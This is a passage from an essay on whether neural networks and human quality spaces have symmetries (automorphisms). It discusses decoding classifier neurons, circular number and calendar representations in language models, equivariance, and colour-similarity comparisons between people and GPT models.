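Nobody could identify the classes in a fully collapsed classifier from the relations among them, just as nobody could reliably translate between symmetrical clouds of embeddings without paired texts. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) similarly notes that when a search engine replaces one model with another, the two models can have the same equally spaced geometry but put corresponding classes in different places. Lässig's experiment, which identified the output neurons of digit classifiers, therefore partly measures how far those networks were from perfect symmetry.

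Lässig's motive was philosophical. A string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that reads it, but Lässig argues that the brain state of someone who sees a red square could not equally be an experience of a green triangle. He defines the ambiguity of a representation R as the conditional entropy H(I|R), the average uncertainty about its interpretation I that remains once R is known. The ambiguity is zero if R determines which of ten digits is represented, and log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, if all ten remain equally likely.

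Lässig generated 1,000 networks of each of three kinds: untrained, trained in the standard way, and trained with 20% dropout. Each network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and ten output neurons. Training consisted of two passes through MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He measured the similarity between two output neurons as the cosine of the angle between their incoming weight vectors.

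He used two methods to identify the shuffled neurons. The first was geometric matching, the search through all orderings described earlier, which he tried on ten test networks of each kind. The second was a learned decoder, a small transformer that had to identify one neuron at a time. He trained it on the tables of cosines from 800 networks and tested it on the other 200.

| Training | Geometric matching | Learned decoder |
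|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% |
| Standard | 38% | 25% |
| Dropout | 100% | 75% |

Chance accuracy is 10%. The two trained kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. Lässig converts the accuracies into limits on ambiguity. An accuracy of 38% means at most 2.92 of the 3.32 bits of uncertainty remain, and perfect accuracy means none remain.

The learned decoder did much worse when Lässig gave it one neuron's similarities to the others but not the others' similarities to each other. Matching also worked well when the reference and test networks had different hidden layers. Another decoder distinguished networks trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones.

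Matching accuracy rose from chance with two neurons to 10 times chance with all ten. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of adding neurons, because even perfect accuracy on k neurons is only k times chance. But accuracy also doubled in absolute terms, even though the number of possible orderings grew from 2 to 3,628,800.

Lässig also tried to recover the position of each input pixel from the similarities among the inputs' outgoing weights. Dropout made this decoding harder. The decoder's predictions explained 84.4% of the variance in pixel position (R²) in standard networks and 69.5% in dropout networks.

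The decoder had to predict only a pixel's distance from the centre of the image. Turning or reflecting a square image keeps every pixel at the same distance from the centre, so the decoder could score well without distinguishing left from right or top from bottom. MNIST digits are centred, and the pixels near the border are almost always blank, so a decoder could do fairly well just by recognising the inputs whose weights had not been shaped by the digits.

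### What the decoding results establish

The 100% result shows that the tables of cosines were far from symmetric in the ten dropout networks tested. If some reordering of the digits had left a network's table nearly unchanged, matching would often have chosen the wrong ordering. The standard networks' 38% result is less conclusive, because it could come from nearly equal spacing or, as we saw, from arrangements that are distinct but unusual. Lässig found that the correct ordering beat many wrong ones by only a small margin, which is compatible with both explanations. Comparing each network's table with reordered copies of itself would distinguish them, but he did not report that test. Neural collapse is unlikely to explain the low score, because the networks were trained for only two passes through the data, far fewer than the hundreds that Papyan and colleagues used.

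Both methods also rely on networks whose labels are already known. Lässig acknowledges that he measured H(I|R, C), where C is background knowledge about the data, the architecture and what to look for. He replies that this knowledge can be inferred from the relations, as his test with digits and clothing suggests. But the decoder in that test had learned from networks with known training data, so it also used background knowledge. This reliance limits what an observer can discover, but a structuralist needs only that each neuron has a unique position, regardless of its label.

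Lässig may not have compared the right relations. He used the weights of the output neurons, whereas a quality space would presumably depend on activity. This would hardly matter in a collapsed network, where the weight vectors line up with the class averages, but his networks had probably not reached that stage. The cosines between the weight vectors can also change without affecting the network's predictions. Adding the same vector to all ten weight vectors changes these cosines, but it shifts all ten scores by the same amount, so every predicted probability stays the same. These networks also have only 100 hidden neurons each and perform one easy task, so the results may not extend to large models.

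### Changing the symmetry without changing the answers

Even if these objections are right, training can change how interchangeable a network's classes are with little effect on its accuracy. Lässig's dropout and standard networks are one example, though they may differ in consistency as well as symmetry.

Label smoothing is a clearer example. It replaces the 1 and the nine 0s in a ten-class label with, say, 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that this pushes each training image towards equal distances from all the wrong classes and almost erases the information about which classes are alike. *Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) compared smoothed and ordinary labels on a collection of clothing pictures. Smoothing placed the class centres at equal distances, while ordinary labels left some closer together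 than others. Accuracy was 82.55% with smoothing and 82.23% without, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The paper's new method, which learns how to divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes, kept the similarities and scored 83.79%, so good performance did not require symmetry.

The choice of optimizer can have a similar effect. Adam and AdamW both shrink the weights slightly at each step, but Adam adds this shrinkage to the gradient before rescaling the sum, while AdamW applies it separately. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues moved gradually from AdamW's rule to Adam's and found that the class averages became more evenly spaced, while accuracy on held-out images hardly changed.

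Their conclusion that AdamW prevents neural collapse does not imply that it prevents symmetry. Their main test is whether the classes' weight vectors sum to zero, and adding the same vector to every class's weights can make a network fail this test without changing its predictions. In the idealised case where they prove that the network fails the test, the final weights still treat every class alike. When they compared the most collapsed run for each optimizer, the class averages were spaced at least as evenly with AdamW as with SGD.

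Equally accurate classifiers can also behave differently, because accuracy depends only on the top answer, while a classifier assigns a probability to every class. Given a photograph of a car, a perfectly collapsed network would assign equal probabilities to "truck" and "frog", whereas a network that had kept the similarities between classes would probably assign a higher probability to "truck". The loss of similarity therefore shows in the full set of probabilities. Two classifiers that always chose the same class could still differ in whether their classes were interchangeable, whatever that would mean for a machine's experience.

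## Networks that represent cyclic quantities as circles

Swapping any two classes of a fully collapsed classifier leaves the geometry of its representations unchanged. Some networks instead arrange items in a ring, where moving one item preserves the arrangement only if the others move with it. The best-understood example is a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic, the kind used to add hours on a clock.

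### Adding numbers modulo 113

In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and worked out how it solved the rest.

1. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113). The frequency k is how many times the numbers wind round the circle. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so each number has a place on five circles.
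2. The attention heads and neurons combine the coordinates of a and b into cos(2πk(a + b)/113) and sin(2πk(a + b)/113). This is the point one reaches by starting at a and turning through b's angle.
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score made of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). All five terms equal 1 for the right answer, and for wrong answers they largely cancel.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70%.

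The circles formed mainly between 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data. The network had already memorised the training sums but still failed on new ones, and its answers hardly changed as the circles formed.

### The 226 automorphisms and what breaks them

An automorphism of an evenly spaced ring of 113 points can send 0 to any of the 113 places. It must then send 1 to one of the two adjacent places, and these two choices determine where every other point goes. So there are 113 × 2 = 226 automorphisms, half of them rotations and half reflections.

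Having five circles doesn't change this. On a circle of radius r and frequency k, the squared distance between a and b is 4r² sin²(πk(a − b)/113). The sum of five such terms depends only on how far apart a and b are, so shifting every number by the same amount preserves all the distances. Extra automorphisms would require different separations to give the same distance. That could happen in other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that simple networks without attention learn all 56 possible frequencies. If those 56 circles had equal radii, all 113 numbers would be equally far apart, like the classes of a collapsed classifier.

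The symmetry comes from the task. If a + b = c, then (a + s) + (b + s) = c + 2s, so shifting every input by s and every answer by 2s produces the same table of sums. The table therefore provides no basis for spacing some numbers differently from others.

It may seem that zero is an exception, since adding it leaves the other number unchanged. But that fact depends on treating the 7 that goes in and the 7 that comes out as the same number. Nanda and colleagues used separate weights for inputs and outputs, so the network doesn't have to treat them as the same. The number of automorphisms therefore depends on what we count as part of the structure:

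| What the structure includes | Automorphisms |
|---|---|
| Distances between the input numbers | 226 |
| Also which inputs lead to which answer, if the answers may be rearranged too | 226 |
| Also the identity of each answer with the input of the same name | 2 |
| Also the output labels, held in place | 1 |

In the third row, a shift by 5 would turn the true sum 0 + 0 = 0 into the false sum 5 + 5 = 5. The only rearrangements that preserve both the sums and the distances are the identity and the reflection that exchanges each n with 113 − n. Both leave zero in place, and the reflection swaps the other 112 numbers in 56 pairs. In the last row, moving a state without moving the labels changes the answer, as in the earlier example with "stop", "wait" and "go".

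All these counts describe an ideal version of the network. The real network learned from a random 30% of the sums, and shifting a random selection gives a different one. In step 2, perfect symmetry requires the product of the two cosines and the product of the two sines to have weights of equal size. For one of the outputs at frequency 42, the sizes were 64.6 and 68.5. The identity is therefore almost certainly the network's only exact automorphism, though the network comes close to having 226 automorphisms.

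### Weekdays and months in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent weekdays and months as circles, although nobody trained them to do so. They applied sparse autoencoders to the models' activations, grouped dictionary elements that pointed in similar directions, and looked at the shapes each group produced.

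Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use such circles, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the state for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. GPT-2 had the circles too but couldn't do arithmetic with them. It got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about what guessing would achieve.

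A model may do cyclic arithmetic without rotating the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the model's state into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114. This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, which show that models read the starting day from the circle but don't show how models add to it.

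Converting months to numbers breaks the circle's symmetry, because December and January are neighbours on the circle but become 12 and 1, the two ends of a line. For offsets of up to one full cycle, most of the model's mistakes occurred when the answer had to pass the end of the cycle. If the structure includes what later layers do with a month, moving every month along by one is not an automorphism.

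The weekday circle is also uneven. A perfect ring of seven has 14 automorphisms, and its neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured gaps from 44.3 to 59.8 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B. Because seven is prime, a rotation can map the seven days onto themselves only if all the gaps are equal, so these measurements rule out every rotation. At most one reflection could remain, and only if the gaps on either side of its mirror line match.

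Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the model uses the points between the days. The number of rotational symmetries depends on this, because a continuous ring would have infinitely many. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the state towards Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues saw similar shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in another direction changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the state towards the centre of the circle, not along its edge.

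Ordinary text moved the states much more, mainly by shifting the whole ring. Across excerpts from web pages, the spread of states for a single weekday was 0.65 times the ring's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days. When the researchers swapped the seven weekdays into the same excerpt and subtracted the average, the spread fell to 0.23. The occupied states therefore look like many copies of seven uneven points, which is much less symmetrical than a smooth circle drawn through them.

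### Circles from word counts

The calendar itself may explain why these circles appear. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often words occur near each other. For words x and y, they compute

M = (Pₓᵧ − PₓPᵧ) / ½(Pₓᵧ + PₓPᵧ),

where Pₓ and Pᵧ are the words' frequencies and Pₓᵧ is how often they occur together. M is positive when they do so more often than chance would produce. For months, it depends mostly on the time between them, so January and February score about the same as November and December.

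Simple word embedding models learn vectors whose inner products approximate M. If M depends only on the gap between months, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, wrapping around at the end. Multiplying M by a wave that repeats a whole number of times a year then only rescales the wave. These waves are therefore eigenvectors of M, and each month's vector consists of their cosine and sine values for that month, as in the network that adds modulo 113. The strongest wave completes one cycle a year and produces the circle.

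Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. The circle remained even when they removed the information about which months occur together. Many other words are associated with particular seasons (in Wikipedia, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August"), and a handful of these words was enough to recover the order of the months.

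"May" sits off the ring in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. If the other eleven months were perfectly placed, displacing May along its own radius would reduce the ring's 24 automorphisms to two, the identity and the reflection through May and November. In Gemma, a prompt that makes clear that "May" is a month moves it back towards the ring. So the symmetry of a machine's representation of the months can depend on a coincidence of English spelling and on the rest of the sentence.

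Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory from circles to other symmetries. They replace each entry of M with the average over all the pairs that a symmetry would make equal, then measure how much of the variation in M these averages explain. For months in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the averages explained 87%. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, where the symmetries are transposing a chord and turning it upside down, they explained 82%. This is enough symmetry to produce recognisable shapes, but the unexplained variation makes an exact automorphism very unlikely.

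### Equivariance and one image in several places

Kanai proposes that a symmetry helps make an experience the kind of experience it is, whereas the discussion so far has covered only how symmetry might leave a quality indeterminate.

The proposal relies on equivariance. A function f is equivariant if changing its input changes its output in a corresponding way. In the notation of *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025), f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in some group. Take a single row of six pixels from a picture of a cat, and join its ends so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. A layer adds each pixel to its right-hand neighbour:

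| Position of the cat | Pixels | State of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 4, 3, 0, 0, 0) |
| One step right | (0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 4, 3, 0, 0) |
| Two steps right | (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 4, 3, 0) |

Moving the cat moves the pattern in the layer by the same amount. The numbers in each state add up to 8 wherever the cat is. This total is invariant, so it carries no information about the cat's location.

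In the talk on AI-PHI, Kanai assigns each sense the group under which its neural representations are equivariant, and attributes particular qualities to partial breaks in that symmetry. In the example, all six positions are alike until something favours one of them. If the layer responded more strongly at the third position, that position would become unique, and only the identity and one reflection would remain of the ring's 12 automorphisms. Zero and May stood out from their rings in the same way. On this proposal, a sense with perfect symmetry would still have a definite character as a sense, but it seems it would have no distinct qualities within it.

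A related preprint, *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, separates what a person perceives from how it varies. In an equivariant network, the six states that the cat produces form an orbit. Treating each orbit as a single point gives the quotient space, where the cat's point is its "signature". A state's position on the orbit, which here corresponds to the cat's location, is an "attribute". Another animal would have another orbit. Learning can move the signatures of cats and dogs closer together or farther apart, but the relations among locations stay fixed because they have the same structure as the group. This would explain why "two steps to the right" means the same for a cat as for a dog.

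A principal bundle is a space divided into orbits that each copy the entire group, with no point marked as the start. This matters for premise 2 because the orbit determines how far apart two locations are but not which of them is the first. Kleiner's talk, listed by World Wide, presents the view that only what every automorphism preserves has a well-defined referent. On that view, "cat" would have a referent but the cat's absolute location would not. A defender could reply that people experience locations relative to other things, such as the lamp next to the cat or the direction of their own gaze. That seems largely right, and it means that an unbroken symmetry need not leave anything in the experience unsettled, because if nothing in the experience corresponds to absolute location, no fact about the experience is missing.

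### Evidence and objections

Kanai's evidence comes from a meta-network, which learns to describe the internal structure of other networks. It put networks trained on images in a separate cluster from networks trained on sounds. This suggests that the kind of input a network is trained on affects its structure in a recognisable way. But images and sounds differ in many ways besides their symmetries, so the result does not show that symmetry is responsible. It also does not test any link to experience.

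It is also doubtful that a symmetry group can identify a sense. In Storan and colleagues' analysis, the months and the twelve major chords have the same symmetry of twelve shifts, although a calendar is very different from a musical scale. Kanai suggests that groups can combine, and a richer combination might separate such cases, but it is hard to tell without details of which groups belong to which sense.

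Another difficulty is that equivariance has to concern internal states, because any device that adds correctly modulo 113 has equivariant input-output behavior. Raising one input by 1 always raises the answer by 1 modulo 113, even if the device looks up every sum in a list. Llama-3.1-8B represents months as a circle but computes its answers on a number line, so it is unclear whether it would meet Kanai's criterion.

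Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) point out in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that most networks, natural or artificial, are not strictly equivariant inside. They describe four neurons that represent a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. A neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus, or zero if that cosine is negative. Suppose there are four stimuli, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the preferred directions line up with the stimuli, each stimulus activates one neuron, all four states are 1.41 apart, and there are 24 automorphisms. If we rotate all the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons. Neighbouring states are then 1 apart and opposite states 1.41 apart, as in a square, and there are only 8 automorphisms.

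Later stages can recover the direction perfectly from either version, so both can perform the same functions with different similarity matrices. Kanai could describe the four preferred directions as a partial breaking of the circle's symmetry. But turning them by 45 degrees would change which directions had distinctive qualities, even though the system could still do everything it did before. The preprint has a related problem, since a principal bundle requires that no shift leaves a state unchanged. A blank wall looks the same after any shift, and evenly spaced stripes look the same after some shifts, so their orbits are smaller than the group. The theory would have to exclude such ordinary sights or use a more general structure.

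Perhaps the most serious objection is that equivariance would also allow qualities to be swapped without anyone noticing. *Inverting qualia with group theory* considers twins who are physically identical but have their experiences of red and blue exchanged. If each twin shouted "RED" when having the experience closest to pure red, a stop sign would make only one of them shout, so they could not be physically identical. The exchange is possible only if every mental operation on colours works the same way before and after it, which is a form of equivariance. A network that treated all its colours equivariantly would therefore have definite relations between colours, but nothing it did could depend on which colour was which.

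## Colour similarity in people and in language models

Human colour vision does not treat all colours alike, and this is the main support for premise 5, the claim that human quality spaces have few automorphisms. Researchers have also asked people and language models to rate the same colours, so we can compare a human similarity matrix with a machine's item by item.

### Which colours could trade places

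In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer asked which colours could be swapped in a person's experience without changing their behaviour. He looked for the symmetries of a colour space with three axes: red–green, blue–yellow and black–white. The best-known candidate, reversing the rainbow, fails because it would swap orange, which looks like a mixture of red and yellow, with blue, which doesn't look like a mixture of anything.

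Reversing the axes, singly or in combination, gives seven other candidates. Saturated yellow is much lighter than saturated blue, so an exchange of blue with yellow can work only if black and white also trade places. For the same reason, black and white can't trade places unless blue and yellow do. This rules out four of the seven. It also rules out a quarter turn of the hue circle, which would put red or green in yellow's place. Palmer thought that the other three might work:

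| Axes reversed | Where the hues between blue and red go | Where pink goes |
|---|---|---|
| Red–green | Between blue and green | Light green |
| Blue–yellow and black–white | Between yellow and red | Dark red |
| All three | Between yellow and green | Dark green |

If these were exact symmetries, red and green would form one orbit, blue and yellow another, and black and white a third. Only mid-grey would be left unchanged by all of them.

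The second column shows why the three exchanges are not exact symmetries. People can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. In the Munsell system, a colour atlas whose steps are meant to look equal, the range from blue to red has more steps than any of the other three ranges between neighbouring pure hues. Each exchange would map this range onto a shorter one, so none of them would be an automorphism of the quality space Rosenthal proposes, which is built from just noticeable differences.

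Colour names are uneven too. English has eleven basic colour terms, including "pink" for light red, but none for light green, dark red or dark green. Palmer's conclusion about the three exchanges depended on whether such categories count. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that names affect perception, which is a reason not to treat them as only labels for experience. Russian has separate words for light and dark blue, and its speakers distinguish those shades faster than English speakers do. If names shape colour space in this way, its symmetry could depend partly on a person's language.

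Colours' relations to other things could also break a symmetry. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), a reply to Palmer, argues that the nature of colour experience depends on these relations as well as on relations among colours. For example, if red is linked to warmth and green is not, swapping red and green would disrupt that link even if colour space were perfectly symmetrical.

The remaining symmetries are approximate, and the simplest is the exchange of red with green. Measurements are needed to determine how closely they hold.

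### Pairing colours without their names

Gromov-Wasserstein matching offers an indirect way to measure this. Like Dar's method for text embeddings, it pairs the items of two dissimilarity tables by their relations alone, without using their names. The pairing minimises the sum, over all i, j, k and l, of

(Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

Here Dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of colours i and j in the first table, and D′ₖₗ is that of colours k and l in the second. Γᵢₖ is the share of colour i that the method assigns to colour k. The score is low when the method assigns pairs of colours in one table to pairs that are about equally dissimilar in the other.

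Suppose both tables contain the triangle from the start of this discussion, with distances AB = 1, AC = 1.2 and BC = 1.5. If each quality has a weight of one third, pairing each with itself scores 0, exchanging B and C scores 0.018, and exchanging A and C scores 0.111. The true pairing has the lowest score, though exchanging B and C comes close. If AB and AC were both 1, exchanging B and C would also score 0, and the method could not distinguish the two pairings.

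The search can get stuck on a poor pairing. To make it easier, researchers add a term that favours blurred pairings, in which each colour's match is spread over several colours. They run the search hundreds of times from random starts and keep the pairing with the lowest score. They use the colour names only afterwards, to count how many colours the method has paired with themselves.

A low count can come from a shared symmetry, as in the translation of embeddings, or from a difference in shape. The score helps to distinguish these causes, because the best pairing has a high score only if the shapes differ.

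### People with typical and colour-blind vision

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 93 colours. They collected similarity ratings online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had red–green deficiencies. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 pairs (which include each colour paired with itself), so the researchers pooled the ratings of random groups of 128 people. They made 20 comparisons of each kind. The table gives the average percentage of colours for which the method ranked the correct partner first, in the top three or in the top five.

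| Groups compared | First choice | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

These results are good evidence for premise 5, at least for pooled judgements. As with the mirrored faces, an exact red–green symmetry should have reversed about half of the 20 comparisons in the first row. A reversed pairing correctly matches only the colours near the mirror plane, such as yellows, blues and greys, so the average of 94% is too high for ten comparisons to have been reversed. When the first choice was wrong, the right colour usually ranked close behind it, which suggests that the method mostly confused similar shades.

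The colour-blind groups matched each other slightly better than the typical groups did, even though reds and greens lie close together in their colour space. This closeness makes red and green easier to confuse, but it does not make the rest of the space mirror-symmetric.

The comparisons between typical and colour-blind groups seem to have failed because the two groups' tables differ in shape, not because they share a symmetry. The tables were fairly similar overall, with a correlation of 0.66 in one example, but the best scores between groups were consistently worse than those within either group.

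The ratings give little information about any single person, as Masafumi Oizumi, one of the senior researchers, noted in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025), a press release about the study. The team estimates that a reliable test would need more than 4,000 ratings from each participant. Without those ratings, an individual's colour space could be more or less symmetrical than the pooled one. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes related work with children and suggests that colour experience may be more universal than researchers had believed.

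The ratings also do not show that two people's reds look the same. Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. *New Scientist* went further, according to IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, and called their research the strongest evidence yet that people share the same experiences of colour. A strict structuralist would have to say that matching structure is sufficient, provided that the structure includes every relation that matters.

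### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The same group had already tried the method on language models in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023). They gave two OpenAI models the 93 colours as hex codes, the six-character codes used on web pages, and had them rate the dissimilarity of each pair from 0 to 7. They averaged the ratings over five runs. For comparison, they also calculated distances between the colours in RGB (red, green and blue values) and in LAB, a standard colour space designed to approximate human perception.

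| Compared with typical participants | Correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

GPT-4 could not have got this result just by converting the codes to RGB or LAB distances, since neither matches human judgements nearly as well. A variant of GPT-4 that was shown patches of colour did slightly worse than the version that was given codes. GPT-3.5 usually paired a colour with a similar one, so it had the broad layout of human colour space but not the detail. The two models differed in size and training data, and only GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so comparing them doesn't reveal which difference mattered.

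The comparison with GPT-4 used less noisy data than the comparison between groups of people. It pooled all 426 typical participants, for up to about 16 ratings per pair of colours, while each group of 128 supplied at most about five. Less noise improves matching, so the 91% and 51% figures do not show that GPT-4 agrees with people better than people agree with one another.

The result bears on premise 4, because GPT-4's answers show much the same asymmetries of colour as people's do. GPT-3.5's lower score does not show that its table was more symmetrical, because its table also differed more from the human one.

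GPT-4 is now an old model, and the closest later studies use other stimuli. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had models that accept images rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They then fitted each model's space to the dimensions people use, with a Procrustes alignment that could also stretch the axes. Correlations for lightness were above 0.9 in every model. Correlations for the red–green dimension were much less consistent, at 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 0.52 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.41 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.32 for GPT-4o.

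GPT-4o's figure rose to 0.80 when the researchers described its ratings with ten dimensions instead of eight. Its ratings apparently reflected hue, but only weakly, perhaps because rocks differ more obviously in other ways. This matters for symmetry because if a system hardly uses hue, swapping a reddish rock with a greenish one that is otherwise alike barely changes the table of ratings.

Training also affects how closely a network's similarity structure matches people's. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) used Gromov-Wasserstein matching to compare 27 vision networks with human judgements of 1,854 objects. Some networks trained with labels matched about 10% of the objects, compared with about 0.05% by chance. No network trained on images alone did better than chance.

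### Rotated and scrambled colour codes

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a language model's knowledge of colour words depends on particular colours or only on the relations among them. They used models trained only on text, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. They prompted each model with examples of colour codes and their names, then asked it to name a new code. In one version they first rotated the colour space, so that every name went with the wrong code but neighbouring colours stayed neighbours. In another they scrambled the codes, which destroyed those relations.

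A parallel test used words for directions. GPT-3's first answer was right about 45% of the time whether or not the directions were rotated, but it did worse when they were scrambled. The smaller models generally did poorly on the task.

If GPT-3 had only been recalling facts from its training text, or only memorising the examples in the prompt, rotation should have reduced its performance as much as scrambling did. Rotation reduced it less, which suggests that GPT-3 already had a map of how the words relate to each other and used the examples to work out the map's orientation.

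This fits the structuralist view of meaning quite well, but it is not evidence of an automorphism. The rotation changes how words correspond to codes but preserves the words' relations to one another. A quarter turn maps the cube of all RGB codes onto itself, but the set of named colours inside the cube does not share this symmetry. For example, the turn can move the code for black to the corner where a bright colour used to be.

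The examples also gave the model the orientation of the colour space, so it did not have to infer this from the relations between colours alone. A stricter test would give examples only of blues, yellows and greys, which stay in place when red and green are swapped. The model could then only guess which of the remaining codes were reds if the relations among its colour words were symmetrical under that swap, but it might be able to work this out if they were not.

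### Answers and activations

The main objection to this evidence from ratings is that a model may have learned from text how people judge colours while its internal states are arranged quite differently. Taniguchi and colleagues point out that even two people who share a structure in language may not share a structure of experience. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine GPT-4's internal representations of colour. A structuralist who accepts premise 3, which ties a machine's experience to its activation space, needs to examine those representations.

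*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's answers reveal about its activations. Eight language models did two tasks with 5,000 common nouns. In the first, a model chose the two words most closely related to a given noun from a list of 16. In the second, it freely named five associations. The researchers turned each set of answers into a similarity matrix and compared it with the similarity matrix of the same model's activations. The average correlation was 0.43 for the first task and 0.18 for the second.

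The average activations of the other seven models predicted a model's activations much better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.43. The answers were coarse, and graded ratings of colours might predict the activations better. Still, with a correlation of 0.43, the two matrices could easily have different symmetries.

The evidence from activations is mixed for colour. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) found that colour words have similar relations in the activations of three early language models and in human colour space, according to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025).

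In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) found a weaker match in newer models. They fed colour descriptions in several languages to six models and compared the activations at each layer with LAB distances, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. The score peaked in early layers and had fallen by about 80% by the last layer. When they used only 122 English descriptions at a time, to match the size of a set of Munsell colours, the five text-only models had average peaks between 0.20 and 0.26 and final scores between 0.08 and 0.17.

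Even the early peak may not reflect much knowledge of colour. In three of the five models it came at layer 0, before any processing, when a description is just the average of its tokens' starting vectors. "Light green" and "dark green" are close at that layer largely because they share a word. This would also explain why descriptions with a basic colour term scored three to four times as high as those without one.

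The low scores also don't show whether models share the human arrangement, because LAB only approximates it. In the earlier test, LAB distances matched only 4.3% of colours with human judgements, so a model with exactly the human arrangement would not get a perfect score against LAB. Loyola and colleagues have other evidence that early layers contain usable information about colour. A simple classifier reading the sixth layer of Mistral-7B separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. But they report that only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they computed between geometry and task performance were statistically significant, so the link between the two is loose.

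For premise 4, it matters more that a space can be unlike human colour space without being symmetrical. If the last layer squeezed all its colours onto a line, the match with human judgements would be poor, but a set of distinct points on a line has at most one automorphism besides the identity. None of these studies reports comparing the table with reordered copies of itself, which would test for symmetry directly and was also not done for Lässig's networks. The test would be easy to run with open weights and the 93 colours.

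The objection from hidden activations also applies to people, because the human tables consist of answers too. Kawakita and colleagues warn that similarity judgements may draw on concepts as well as on how colours look. A person who has learned that pink is a kind of red may rate the two as similar partly for that reason. It would be unfair to conclude that machines have the more symmetrical space by comparing their activations with people's ratings, because the human counterpart of an activation table is a table of brain activity.

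## The same symmetries in the brain

We can treat a brain's activity as a list of numbers, one for each neuron, and ask whether the brain would still work as before if that list were reordered or rotated. This lets us compare the symmetries of brains and machines more directly than colour ratings do.

### Renaming neurons

A standard simplified model treats the firing rates of a brain's neurons as a vector r. Each neuron adds up the other neurons' rates, weighted by the strength of its connections to them, together with some input from the senses. It then turns this total into its next rate:

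r_next = φ(Wr + u).

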